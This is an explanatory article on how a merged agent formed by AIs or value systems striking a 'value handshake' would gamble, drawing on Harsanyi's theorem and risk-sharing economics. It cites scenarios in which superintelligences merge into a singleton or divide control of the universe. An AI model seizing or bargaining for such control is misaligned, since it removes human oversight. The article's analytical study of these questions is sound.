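# Risk attitudes of an AI formed by merging or bargaining among different value systems

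## What does it mean for a merged agent to gamble more or less than its members?

A merged agent is a single decision-maker that acts for several agents with different goals. These agents, called its members, may be people, companies, states, AI systems, or value systems such as rival moral theories. A joint venture between two firms is an everyday example. Writers on AI have mostly considered competing superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that merge instead of fighting.

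Members differ in what they want and in how much they will risk to get it. One may accept a coin toss between doubling its resources and losing them all, while another refuses the same bet even at much better odds. The merged agent will have its own attitude to risk, which need not be the average of its members' attitudes and could in principle lie outside their range. That would matter most in a singleton, a single decision-maker without effective rivals, because nobody could stop it from taking a bad bet.

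### The value handshake

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on superintelligence, compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own ends. Dai thought two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions (the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes), checking its design once during construction, and giving it their information and assets. If so, he suggested, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

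The phrase "values handshake" comes from a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. It appears in an archived early version, *2,302,554,979 BC; Galactic Core*. Alexander later republished the story as *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) and dated it to about five years earlier. In the story, a newly awakened AI simulates an older and stronger one to negotiate its own surrender. The simulated AI replies that some superintelligences adopt the "vector average" of their two value systems, while others leave the weaker party alone with its own star system.

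Alexander gave the fuller account in an April Fools' Day essay, *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). In it, humans have made an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens have made one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two meet. War has drawbacks for both: the loser is wiped out, resources go into weapons, a hard-fought victory leaves the winner vulnerable to a third party, and a losing superintelligence might do something drastic, such as destroying the universe. Both sides can forecast the result. If they agree that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60%, they can rewrite themselves as a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The forum LessWrong uses this passage as the definition on its page *Values handshakes*.

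Nobody has observed a value handshake. The case for it consists of Dai's analogy with corporations, a thought experiment and some fiction, and it depends heavily on the assumption that AIs could verify what they are agreeing to. People still discuss the idea, though. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge named merging into "joint utility functions" as one way a society of AIs could differ from a human economy, since economics assumes that agents stay separate.

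### Dividing, adding and building

Three different arrangements go under the name of a handshake, and they do different things to risk attitudes.

The simplest deal is to divide resources. AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* lists this option first, with two AIs that have incompatible goals splitting the universe into volumes according to their military strength. Each party then uses its share as it likes and keeps its own attitude to risk. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, three AIs divide outer space, with one getting 50% and the others 25% each. The AI that represents the United States and its allies would probably win a war, but it settles for 25%, partly because war would kill people and partly because it prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. So the members'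 attitudes to risk can shape the terms of a deal before any merged agent exists.

The second arrangement is to multiply each member's utility function by a weight and have the merged agent maximise the sum. This is Dai's version, and it differs from Alexander's 60-40 mix, though people often treat them as the same. Suppose each AI's utility is the fraction of the universe that holds its favourite object, and the two objects take the same resources to make. If the paperclip AI has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI 0.4, the sum is largest when the merged agent makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would get nothing and would have no reason to agree to the merger. The same weights do produce the 60-40 mix if each AI's utility is the logarithm of its fraction, so that each further paperclip matters less than the one before. How the merged agent divides resources therefore depends on the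 shape of the members' utility functions, which also determines attitudes to risk.

Members can also jointly build an agent and write its instructions together, without committing in advance to a sum of their utilities. Andrew Critch's examples in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) are two nations that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together or race to build two, and a couple buying a domestic robot. In the scenario AI 2027, an American and a Chinese AI can co-design a superintelligence that carries out a compromise between them and then replaces both. The replacement is gradual, which protects the deal because a side that defects when 30% of its infrastructure already runs the new AI has to fight that 30% as well as its adversary. Joint building also does not require members to have explicit utility functions, which AIs made by training neural networks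 may well lack. But the members must still bargain over the instructions. One well-known bargaining rule, the Nash product, multiplies the members' gains instead of adding their utilities.

### Utility and risk

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Roughly, the conditions are that the agent can rank all gambles without cycles, that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which of the two it prefers. An observer can work out the function from the agent's choices, except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary. The choice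 of unit doesn't matter for a lone agent, but the weights a merged agent gives to its members' utilities have no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each member's utility.

Suppose an agent with no resources is offered a coin toss that gives 100 units on heads and nothing on tails, or 50 on average. The agent's certainty equivalent for the toss is the sure amount it values exactly as much. If its utility equals its resources, the toss has an expected utility of 50, so its certainty equivalent is 50 and it is risk-neutral in resources. If its utility is the square root of its resources, heads gives a utility of 10 and tails 0, so the expected utility is 5 and the certainty equivalent is 25. This second agent is risk-averse in resources because it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and the gap between 50 and 25 measures how risk-averse it is in this case.

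Economists also use a measure that does not depend on one particular gamble. Absolute risk aversion is the ratio −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope of the utility function at a given level of resources and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The ratio is higher where the curve bends more sharply. To avoid a small gamble with an average gain of zero, an agent will give up roughly half its absolute risk aversion times the gamble's variance. The square-root agent has an absolute risk aversion of 1/(2w) at resources w, so with 100 units it would give up about a quarter of a unit to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose 10.

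Risk tolerance is the inverse of absolute risk aversion. For the same agent it is 2w, so it grows as the agent gets richer. With the family of utility functions u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), both quantities stay the same at every level of wealth. This family is called CARA, for constant absolute risk aversion, and the coefficient a is the risk aversion. A CARA agent with a = 0.02 has a risk tolerance of 50 and values the toss for 100 at about 28, however rich it is.

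An agent that maximises expected utility is by definition "risk-neutral in utility", but it can still be cautious about the things it values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. She is therefore indifferent between a sure half and a two-thirds chance of the whole cake. Somebody who valued cake in proportion to its size would accept a one-half chance, so Alice is cautious about cake. Similarly, a merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of utilities is risk-neutral in that sum, but this alone doesn't determine how it will gamble with money, computing power or galaxies.

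Whether AIs would agree to a value handshake depends on their attitude to risk, as the commenter aphyer noted under *[REPOST] The Demiurge's Older Brother*. An AI whose utility is linear in paperclips would rather have a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them than the certainty of half a universe. An AI with logarithmic utility has far more reason to negotiate. The objection is sound, though it doesn't rule out a handshake between linear AIs. A linear AI with a 60% chance of winning a war values that chance as much as a guaranteed 60% of the universe, so its only reason to negotiate is to avoid the losses from war. Those losses could be large, and Alexander lists many of them, but AIs that are already averse to risk would be much easier to persuade.

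### Gambles that members can share

Members can judge a merged agent's policy *ex ante*, before anyone knows how events will turn out, or afterwards. Under the ex ante Pareto rule, the merged agent must not choose a policy if every member expects to do better under the same alternative. Each member forms this expectation from its own beliefs, which matters when members disagree about the odds. Critch likewise defines a Pareto optimal policy for two players as one with no alternative that both would strictly prefer. Critch and Russell also rule out a policy if some alternative would help one member and hurt none. By Harsanyi's theorem, when members share their beliefs, the ex ante Pareto rule leads to a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

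How the rule applies to a gamble depends on whether the gamble is divisible, meaning that members can share its gains and losses among themselves. An investment that may return a large profit or a large loss is divisible because two members can take half each, or one can take most of the risk in return for most of the profit. A gamble is indivisible if its result falls on all members alike. An experiment that will either double everything the members own or destroy it is indivisible, because no contract can leave one member safe while the other is ruined.

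When a gamble is indivisible, each member faces the same prospect whether it acts alone or as part of the merged agent. The merged agent therefore violates the ex ante Pareto rule if it accepts a gamble that every member would refuse, or refuses one that every member would accept. When a gamble can be divided, a member acting alone must bear all of it and may refuse for that reason, but within the merged agent it bears only a share. The merged agent can then accept a gamble that every member would have refused alone, and all of them may be glad that it did.

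### Bolder, more cautious, or in between

We can compare a merged agent with its members precisely by finding the merged agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble and that of each member facing the same gamble alone. For example, if the members are the risk-neutral agent and the square-root agent, their certainty equivalents for the toss that pays 100 or nothing are 50 and 25.

- If it is above 50, the merged agent is bolder than its members. Offered a sure 55 in place of the toss, both members would take the 55, and the merged agent might still toss.
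- If it is below 25, the merged agent is more cautious than its members. Some sure amount, say 20, is too little to tempt either member away from the toss and yet may be enough for the merged agent.
- If it lies from 25 to 50, the merged agent is in between. It never goes against a unanimous preference of its members on this toss, and where they disagree it sides with one of them.

The verdict holds for that gamble only. An agent can be bolder than its members about small investments and in between about large ones.

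Wealth can also distort the comparison. A merged agent usually controls its members' pooled resources, and an agent with square-root utility is less averse to a coin toss for given stakes when it has 200 units than when it has 100. If the merged agent gambles more than its members, part of the difference may therefore come from its greater wealth rather than a change in values. Utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) remove this effect, which is one reason economists like to start with them.

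When a gamble has no sure payment to compare it with, the natural measure of an agent's risk attitude is the lowest probability of success at which it will go ahead. In the experiment that either doubles all resources or destroys them, assuming each member's share of the total stays the same, a member with linear utility goes ahead if the chance of success is above 50%, while a member with square-root utility needs about 71%. A merged agent of these two would be bolder than both if it went ahead at 40%, and more cautious than both if it required 80%. If the second member had logarithmic utility instead, it would refuse at any odds short of certainty, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and no merged agent could be more cautious than that.

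## What does Harsanyi's theorem imply about risk?

The economist John Harsanyi published his theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He wanted to know how a person should rank social situations that affect many people, but the mathematics applies to any agent that chooses on behalf of others. For a merged agent the premises are:

- Each member maximises expected utility.
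- The merged agent also maximises expected utility.
- All of them use the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, the merged agent is indifferent too.

It follows that the merged agent's utility function V is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that affects no choice:

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The indifference premise is weaker than the ex ante Pareto rule. It allows negative weights, so a merged agent could satisfy it while working against one of its members. Harsanyi noted in a footnote that ruling this out requires another postulate. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) proves that all the weights can be positive if the merged agent must also prefer any option that some member likes better and none likes less.

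The premise about probabilities is easy to overlook because Harsanyi treats the probabilities as given in each option. The theorem does not extend well to agents who form their own probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) think this casts doubt on using it for any purpose.

Harsanyi's own proof also relied on an unstated assumption, according to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). He assumed that members' outcomes can be freely recombined, so that Alice's outcome from one situation can go with Bob's from another. This would be a bad assumption for two AIs that share a universe, since they can't both fill all of it. The theorem also holds without this assumption, though the weights may then not be unique.

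### A proof on a chart

Take two members, Alice and Bob, and plot Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis of a chart and Bob's on the vertical axis.

1. Each policy is a point. Suppose one policy gives Alice 10 and Bob 0, another gives Alice 0 and Bob 10, and a compromise gives Alice 7 and Bob 6.
2. The merged agent can also toss a coin to choose a policy. A fair coin between the two extreme policies gives each member an expected utility of 5, which is halfway along the straight line between their points. Other odds give the other points on the line. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set.
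3. The compromise is Pareto optimal, so no achievable point lies above and to the right of it. The region above and to the right is convex as well. Two convex regions that do not overlap always have a straight line between them, and here that line passes through the compromise. Mathematicians call it a supporting line.
4. All points on the line have the same value of w₁ × Alice's utility + w₂ × Bob's utility, where the slope of the line determines the ratio of the weights. No achievable point lies beyond the line, so the compromise has the highest weighted sum available.

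In this example the compromise is at a corner with many supporting lines, so any ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's between 4/7 and 2 selects it.

The LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem* states this result for any number of members. If the achievable set is convex, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of utilities, with no negative weights. This is weaker than Harsanyi's claim because, as *Total utilitarianism is fine* points out, it shows that a weighted sum can produce any optimal choice, but not that the merged agent has to use one. For example, a merged agent that multiplied Alice's and Bob's utilities would pick the same compromise, because 7 × 6 is the largest product available.

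The remaining step uses the premise that the merged agent maximises expected utility. Because the agent is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility depends only on where an option lies on the chart. A fair coin flip between two options lies halfway between them, and its utility for the merged agent is also halfway between theirs. The merged agent's utility must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line, which makes it a weighted sum of the members' utilities with the same weights everywhere. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gives a full proof using a separating hyperplane, the equivalent of the line for more than two members.

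Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the same conclusion by dividing fruit between two people, and one step of their proof has a consequence for risk. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, which neither wants. In the other, exactly one of them gets a fruit they like, and the coin decides who. Each person has a 50% chance of getting a fruit they like in either prospect, so the merged agent must be indifferent between the two.

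A merged agent of this kind therefore has no special aversion to everyone losing at once. It treats a 50% chance that both members lose everything as no worse than a coin flip that decides which one of them loses everything. Anyone who thinks the shared loss is worse has to include that in the members' own utilities, for instance by supposing that Ann cares whether Bob loses everything.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal to derive an AI's goals from what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The post advises against adding other terms to the AI's utility function, such as one for equality, on the grounds that the theorem's premises are more trustworthy than the intuitions behind those terms.

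### Indivisible gambles

Now suppose that a gamble changes some quantity x that all members have in common, such as the total resources of the merged agent, and that every member wants more of it. The merged agent's utility is V(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x). Its absolute risk aversion is −V″/V′, and if Aᵢ is the absolute risk aversion of member i, this works out as

A(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ′(x)Aᵢ(x) / Σ wᵢuᵢ′(x)

This is an average of the members' risk aversions, in which each member counts in proportion to wᵢuᵢ′(x), its weight multiplied by the utility it would gain from one more unit of x. For small gambles, the merged agent's risk aversion therefore lies within the range of its members' risk aversions.

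The same is true of large gambles, because the merged agent cannot overrule a unanimous preference under the ex ante Pareto rule. The risk-neutral agent values a coin toss for 100 units or nothing at 50, and the square-root agent values it at 25. If both utilities are scaled to 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 units, then weighted equally, the merged agent values the toss at about 38.

This result depends on the gamble being indivisible and on every member wanting more of x. If members can share the gains and losses, their risk tolerances add together, and the merged agent can be less risk-averse than any of them. If a member wants less of x, its marginal utility is negative, so the formula is no longer an ordinary average and the merged agent's risk aversion can fall outside the members' range.

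Harsanyi's conclusion still roughly holds when a merger departs slightly from his premises. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a merged agent violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a certain amount, its utility stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. But the bound applies to the level of utility, while risk aversion depends on its curvature. A small change in a utility function can bend it sharply over a short stretch, so the merged agent could still behave oddly towards very small gambles.

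### How the average moves

The weights in the average change with x even though w₁, w₂ and the rest stay the same, because the members' marginal utilities change. CARA members show this clearly, since each has the same risk aversion at every level of resources. Suppose a bold member has a coefficient of 0.01, a cautious one has 0.05, and both have a weight of 1. For a coin toss that adds 100 units or nothing, the bold member's certainty equivalent is always 38.0 and the cautious member's is always 13.7. The merged agent's depends on how much it already has:

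| Resources before the toss | Bold member's share in the average | Merged agent's absolute risk aversion | Merged agent's certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (a debt) | 0.4% | 0.050 | 13.9 |
| 0 | 17% | 0.043 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.013 | 37.1 |
| 200 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 38.0 |

The merged agent behaves almost exactly like its cautious member when it is in debt, and like its bold member when it has 200 units. The cautious member's utility curve is very steep at low levels, so it has far more at stake there than the bold member. The curve flattens quickly, so once there is plenty for everyone, the cautious member has little left to gain and hardly affects the decision.

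The merged agent therefore becomes less risk-averse as it gets richer, although neither of its members does. In general, when all the members are CARA, the merged agent's risk aversion falls with wealth at a rate equal to the variance of their coefficients, weighted as in the average.

Giving the cautious member more weight only postpones this. If its weight is ten times as large, the merged agent needs about 58 more units to become just as bold. Negotiators who set the weights while the merged agent has few resources may get the risk attitude they wanted, then find that it changes when the agent controls much more.

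### Members with unbounded utility

The cautious member's utility in this example never exceeds 1, however much the merged agent acquires, while a member with linear utility has no such limit. When the two merge, the linear member dominates decisions about very large prizes, because a large enough prize raises the linear member's term in the sum by more than the cautious member's term could fall.

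Suppose the linear member's utility is x/1,000, the cautious member's is 1 − exp(−0.05x), and their weights are equal. The merged agent has 100 units and can stake them all on a 1% chance of a prize. The linear member would take this gamble for any prize above 10,000. The cautious member would never take it, because its expected utility would fall from 0.993 to at most 0.01. The merged agent would take it for any prize above about 108,000. Even if the cautious member had 99 times as much weight as the linear one, the merged agent would take it for any prize above about 9.7 million.

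This is consistent with the result that the merged agent's risk attitude lies between those of its members. When the two members disagree about large enough prizes, the merged agent always sides with the same one. Prizes that large could be the only ones that matter to a singleton with very large resources.

A member with logarithmic utility treats total ruin as infinitely bad, so with any positive weight it can veto every gamble that carries a chance of ruin. No finite prize for a linear member can outweigh that chance. When the merged agent can't lose everything, a linear member outweighs a logarithmic one for large prizes, because the logarithmic member's marginal utility keeps falling.

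Some versions of expected utility theory don't allow unbounded utilities. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) uses axioms that cover every probability distribution over outcomes and imply that each member's utility is bounded. Hosoya assumes a weaker form of continuity, which allows unbounded utilities. If all utilities are bounded, no member can dominate without limit. But members may still differ in how soon their utility levels off, and the one whose utility levels off last will govern decisions about the largest amounts, as the bold CARA member does.

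### Can rescaling the utilities prevent this?

The unit of each member's utility is arbitrary, and Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. A natural approach is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them. One method assigns each member a utility of 0 for its worst option and 1 for its best. Economists call this relative utilitarianism when the weights are equal. Another method scales utilities to have the same variance across the options.

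For amounts between 0 and 1,000, the utilities of the linear and the cautious member already have almost the same range, from 0 to 1. Scaling by variance over the same amounts, evenly spread, gives the cautious member more weight. Its utility is nearly constant across most of these amounts, so its variance is small and the scaling magnifies the differences that remain. The merged agent still accepts the 1% gamble if the prize is large enough, but the prize must be about 300,000, compared with 108,000 under scaling by range.

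The members could instead rescale their utilities whenever a larger prize becomes available. If the largest prize is one million, and each member's utility runs from 0 to 1 over the whole range, the merged agent will stake its 100 units on the million only if the chance of success is about 50% or more. This stops the linear member from making the merged agent take a gamble that will probably fail. But the weights now depend on which prizes are available, so the merged agent no longer maximises the expected value of one utility function, and adding a prize that nobody chooses can change its decisions about the other options.

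Rescaling also gives the cautious member practically no extra influence once the merged agent is rich. Above 200 units, the cautious member's utility is already more than 0.9999. If every outcome of a gamble is above that level, the merged agent will be practically risk-neutral under either method of scaling.

### May the whole be more careful than its parts?

Suppose each member owns its own resources and the merged agent manages them. Some gambles affect only Alice's resources. Bob is indifferent among them, so the merged agent has to rank them exactly as Alice does and can't be more cautious with her resources than she would be.

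Hosoya thinks this is too strong. He thinks people act more carefully on behalf of a society than in their private affairs, which Harsanyi's premise about indifference does not allow. The disagreement goes back to the 1970s. Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen had questioned whether social choices should satisfy the conditions of expected utility theory, Diamond because he thought fairness could require a coin toss. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act for others must follow, if anything, "higher standards of rationality". Sen answered that he did not believe such standards included independence, the condition about mixing two gambles with the same third one. Hosoya goes further and takes higher standards to mean greater aversion to risk.

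The objection is more convincing for governments and guardians than for a merger of AIs. If a merged agent refuses a gamble with Alice's resources that Alice would have accepted, she is worse off by her own standards and nobody else is better off. It's hard to see why informed members would agree to that. A guardian may have good reason to be more careful than a ward who misjudges risks, but Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that one could replace people's actual preferences with those they would show with perfect information, logic and care. Each member's utility function would then already include any caution needed to correct that member's mistakes, so the merged agent would not have to add it.

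Hosoya accepts that the problem disappears when the "members" are one person's criteria for a dinner, such as taste, salt and sugar. An AI that weighs several moral theories may be more like such a person than a society, although the theories may still recommend different attitudes to risk.

### Do these utilities measure anything worth adding?

The best-known criticism of Harsanyi is that his mathematics is sound but may have nothing to do with utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi added up von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which an observer can infer from choices among gambles. Sen argued that these two quantities need not be the same, and that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual well-being to add up.

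In an example from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with 0, although total well-being is the same. An agent that maximises the sum of these utilities gives priority to the worse off, which utilitarians do not do. Harsanyi's theorem thus connects the members' attitudes to risks to their own well-being with the merged agent's attitude to inequality. If the members are risk-neutral, the merged agent is indifferent to how well-being is distributed, and if they are risk-averse, it prefers a more equal distribution.

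The economist John Weymark added that using a sum is partly a convention. Ranking options by u₁ + u₂ gives the same order as ranking them by exp(u₁) × exp(u₂), and exp(u₁) ranks outcomes for the first member in the same order as u₁. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities have the advantage that their averages represent preferences among gambles, but no one has to use them to measure welfare.

Harsanyi did not think there was a real issue. In a 1977 reply, which Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, he argued that anybody who accepts the premises must act as a utilitarian would. He described doing so while refusing to call the utilities "welfare" as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right in a way. She argues that before decision theory, people could say one life was better than another,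 but the word "well-being" did not determine how much better, and preferences among gambles offer one way to settle this. Harsanyi therefore had no precise older quantity to confuse with utility. Ng (1999) defends him more directly, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from an arbitrary zero point.

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen by starting, as he does, with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, measured without reference to gambles. They then suppose that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By the theorem, the utilitarian must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Because both sums give the same ranking, one must be an increasing function of the other. If people's preferences are diverse enough, this is possible only when each person's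 utility is a straight-line function of their well-being, so the two quantities match up to the weights.

Hosoya proves a similar result and draws nearly the opposite lesson. He compares Harsanyi's theorem with a parallel one about the strength of people's preferences, and shows that if the premises of both hold, strength of preference and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility must be the same. Since the two look unrelated, he concludes that some premise must be much stronger than it appears. Both readings are consistent with the mathematics, so a follower of Sen could give Fleurbaey and Mongin the same answer and deny that a utilitarian ranking can be extended to gambles in the way they suppose.

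The result about indivisible gambles does not depend on who is right. Members negotiating a merger want to know what the merged agent will choose, and von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are constructed to describe choices. Replacing them with other numbers that represent the same preferences would not change anyone's certainty equivalent for any gamble.

The dispute does matter if someone claims that a particular set of weights is fair. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because the utilities of different people have no common unit. Mongin (1994) likewise considers the theorem less significant if comparisons between people need a separate argument. Harsanyi's premises allow the bold member a weight of either 0.99 or 0.01, and one of the resulting merged agents can accept a gamble that the other rejects.

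## Does sharing wins and losses make a coalition bolder?

When a gamble affects all members alike, the merged agent's risk aversion is an average of theirs. If the coalition can instead divide each gain and loss among its members, it may accept gambles that every member would refuse alone.

Economists studied risk sharing among insurers and investors in the 1960s. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurance companies that trade parts of their risks. He found that companies that take the market price of risk as given will not generally reach a Pareto optimal division, so they have to negotiate. Robert Wilson, in *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), analysed groups that choose a gamble together and share the payoff. Pratt and Zeckhauser later described such a group as agents who must agree unanimously on which risk to take and how to divide the result. A merged agent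 whose members want different things but can all use the same resources is similar to such a group.

### Why risk tolerances add up

Suppose the members are risk-averse, hold the same beliefs, and care only about their own share of the resources. The total W depends on how the gamble turns out, so they need a rule that fixes each member's share xᵢ for every possible total. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer’s risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, cite Borch and Wilson for the basic result. A rule is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some set of positive weights, it solves this problem at every total:

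maximise w₁u₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ), where x₁ + … + xₙ = W

This is Harsanyi's weighted sum again, except that each member's utility now depends on their own share instead of a quantity common to all. Let V(W) be the highest weighted sum the members can reach by dividing a total of W. V is then the coalition's utility function, and we can derive its risk tolerance in four steps.

1. At the best division, one more unit must add the same amount to the sum whoever receives it. Otherwise the members could raise the sum by moving a unit from one of them to another. So wᵢuᵢ′(xᵢ) is the same for every member, and it equals V′(W).
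2. If W rises slightly, these marginal values all change by the same amount. So wᵢuᵢ″(xᵢ), multiplied by member i's part of the extra unit, equals V″(W).
3. Dividing the second equation by the first shows that member i's part of the extra unit is τᵢ/T, where τᵢ is the member's risk tolerance and T is the coalition's.
4. The members' parts of the extra unit add up to one, so T = τ₁ + … + τₙ.

The coalition's risk tolerance is therefore the sum of its members' tolerances, and each member bears risk in proportion to its own tolerance. Hara and colleagues credit both results to Wilson. They also point out that a coalition of n members is at least as risk-tolerant as its boldest member and at most n times as tolerant, with every member's tolerance measured at the share it receives.

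Shared beliefs are essential, because otherwise the members' expected utilities do not combine into the expected value of a single function V. In *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) derived an approximate version of the aggregation result for people who trade in markets without a common sharing rule, provided they have identical beliefs and prices do not affect how income is distributed.

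### Two refusals and one acceptance

Suppose two CARA members have coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, so their risk tolerances are 100 and 50. Someone offers an even chance of winning 100 or losing 55, which gains 22.5 on average.

| | Value of the gamble (certainty equivalent) | Largest loss acceptable against a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold member alone | −4.9 | 49 |
| Cautious member alone | −22.5 | 31 |
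| Coalition | +3.3 | 59 |

Each member would refuse the gamble alone, but together they have a risk tolerance of 150, or a risk-aversion coefficient of 1/150, and they accept it. They split the result two to one, so the bold member wins 66.7 or loses 36.7 and the cautious member wins 33.3 or loses 18.3. The bold member values its share at 2.2, and the cautious member values its share at 1.1.

An equal split would work less well because the cautious member would either win 50 or lose 27.5. It values that gamble at −2.5, so it would refuse unless the bold member paid it to take part.

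Sharing makes a coalition bolder because a member's risk premium, the amount they would give up to avoid the risk, grows faster than the size of the gamble. For small gambles the premium is proportional to the variance, and halving a gamble divides its variance by four. If two identical members take half each, each has a quarter of the original premium, so their combined premium is half the original. As more members join, the combined premium approaches zero, and a large enough coalition will accept almost any small gamble that gains on average.

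When CARA members can share gains and losses, their weights determine only the fixed payments between them and do not affect the coalition's decisions about risk. With indivisible gambles, the risk attitude of the agent formed from members with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05 depended on both its weights and its resources. If the same two members can share gains and losses, the coalition's coefficient is always 1/120, or about 0.008, which makes it bolder than either member.

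### Bolder about gambles of what size?

The coalition is bolder than any one member about a gamble of a given size, but it also has more resources and may face larger gambles. Suppose ten members, each with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, are jointly offered a gamble that wins 1,000 or loses 550. Each member's tenth is a chance to win 100 or lose 55, which it would refuse alone. The coalition also refuses, because its risk tolerance and the gamble are both ten times as large.

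Economists therefore also use relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by the agent's resources. It is 1/2 for an agent with square-root utility and 1 for an agent with logarithmic utility, at any level of resources. Its inverse is relative risk tolerance. Hara and colleagues show that a coalition's relative risk tolerance is the average of its members', weighted by the resources each holds. Two square-root members with 100 units each have a combined absolute risk tolerance of 400, the same as one square-root agent with 200 units.

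A coalition that shares wins and losses is bolder than its members about opportunities that stay the same size as the coalition grows, such as a single research project that a thousand members could fund together. When it decides what fraction of all its resources to risk, its boldness falls between that of its most and least cautious members.

Companies seem to be much more cautious than the theory suggests. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) cites interviews by the decision analyst Ronald Howard in which top executives typically stated a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of their firm's equity. For a rough comparison, suppose the shareholders have a relative risk aversion of 7, the median in a study that Hara and colleagues cite, and keep a tenth of their wealth in the firm. Their combined risk tolerance would be about 1.4 times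 the equity, more than eight times what the executives stated.

A likely reason is that executives have their own jobs and reputations at stake, one of the agency costs Dai thought merging AIs could avoid. If he was right, a coalition of AIs might follow the theory more closely than companies do. But the comparison is crude, and executives may not act the way they say they do in interviews.

### Who carries the risk as the coalition grows richer?

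CARA members always split a gamble in the same proportions. Members who differ in relative risk aversion do not. Suppose a bold member has logarithmic utility and a cautious one has a relative risk aversion of 2, with weights that give each of them half when the coalition has 200 units. The best division at other totals is then as follows (an illustration):

| Coalition's resources | Bold member's share of the resources | Bold member's part of a small gain or loss | Coalition's relative risk aversion |
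|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 25% | 1.75 |
| 200 | 50% | 67% | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 89% | 1.11 |
| 20,000 | 93% | 96% | 1.04 |

The bold member gets most of the resources when the coalition is rich and accepts very little when it is poor. This protects the cautious member from poverty, and both prefer it to a fixed split. The coalition therefore behaves more and more like its bold member as it gets richer.

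Hara and colleagues prove in general that if members have constant but different levels of relative risk aversion, the coalition's relative risk aversion falls steadily as its resources grow, from the highest level among its members towards the lowest. The boldest members' share of the resources, and of each further gain or loss, approaches 100%. Members between the boldest and the most cautious take a growing share of each extra unit at first and a shrinking share later.

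People differ enough in their risk aversion for this to matter. In the study mentioned above, 5% of people had a relative risk aversion of 33 or more, and another 5% had 1.3 or less. A coalition of such people would be extremely cautious when poor and fairly bold when rich, even though no member's relative risk aversion had changed.

A bold member can also come to dominate decisions about indivisible gambles, but here the cautious member has been compensated. It agreed that it might end up with a tiny fraction of the resources in exchange for getting more when resources were scarce.

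Replacing a member with a bolder one can make the coalition more cautious. *Collective risk aversion* (2013) finds that when two members share risk efficiently, making one of them more risk-tolerant raises the coalition's risk tolerance at some levels of wealth and lowers it at others. Suppose the bold member above had square-root utility instead of logarithmic utility, with the weights again chosen to give an equal split at 200 units. The coalition's risk tolerance there would rise from 150 to 250. At 20 units it would fall from 11.5 to 10.2, because the bolder member would have traded away almost its whole share in bad times, leaving the cautious member with nearly everything.

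### When splitting a gamble saves nothing

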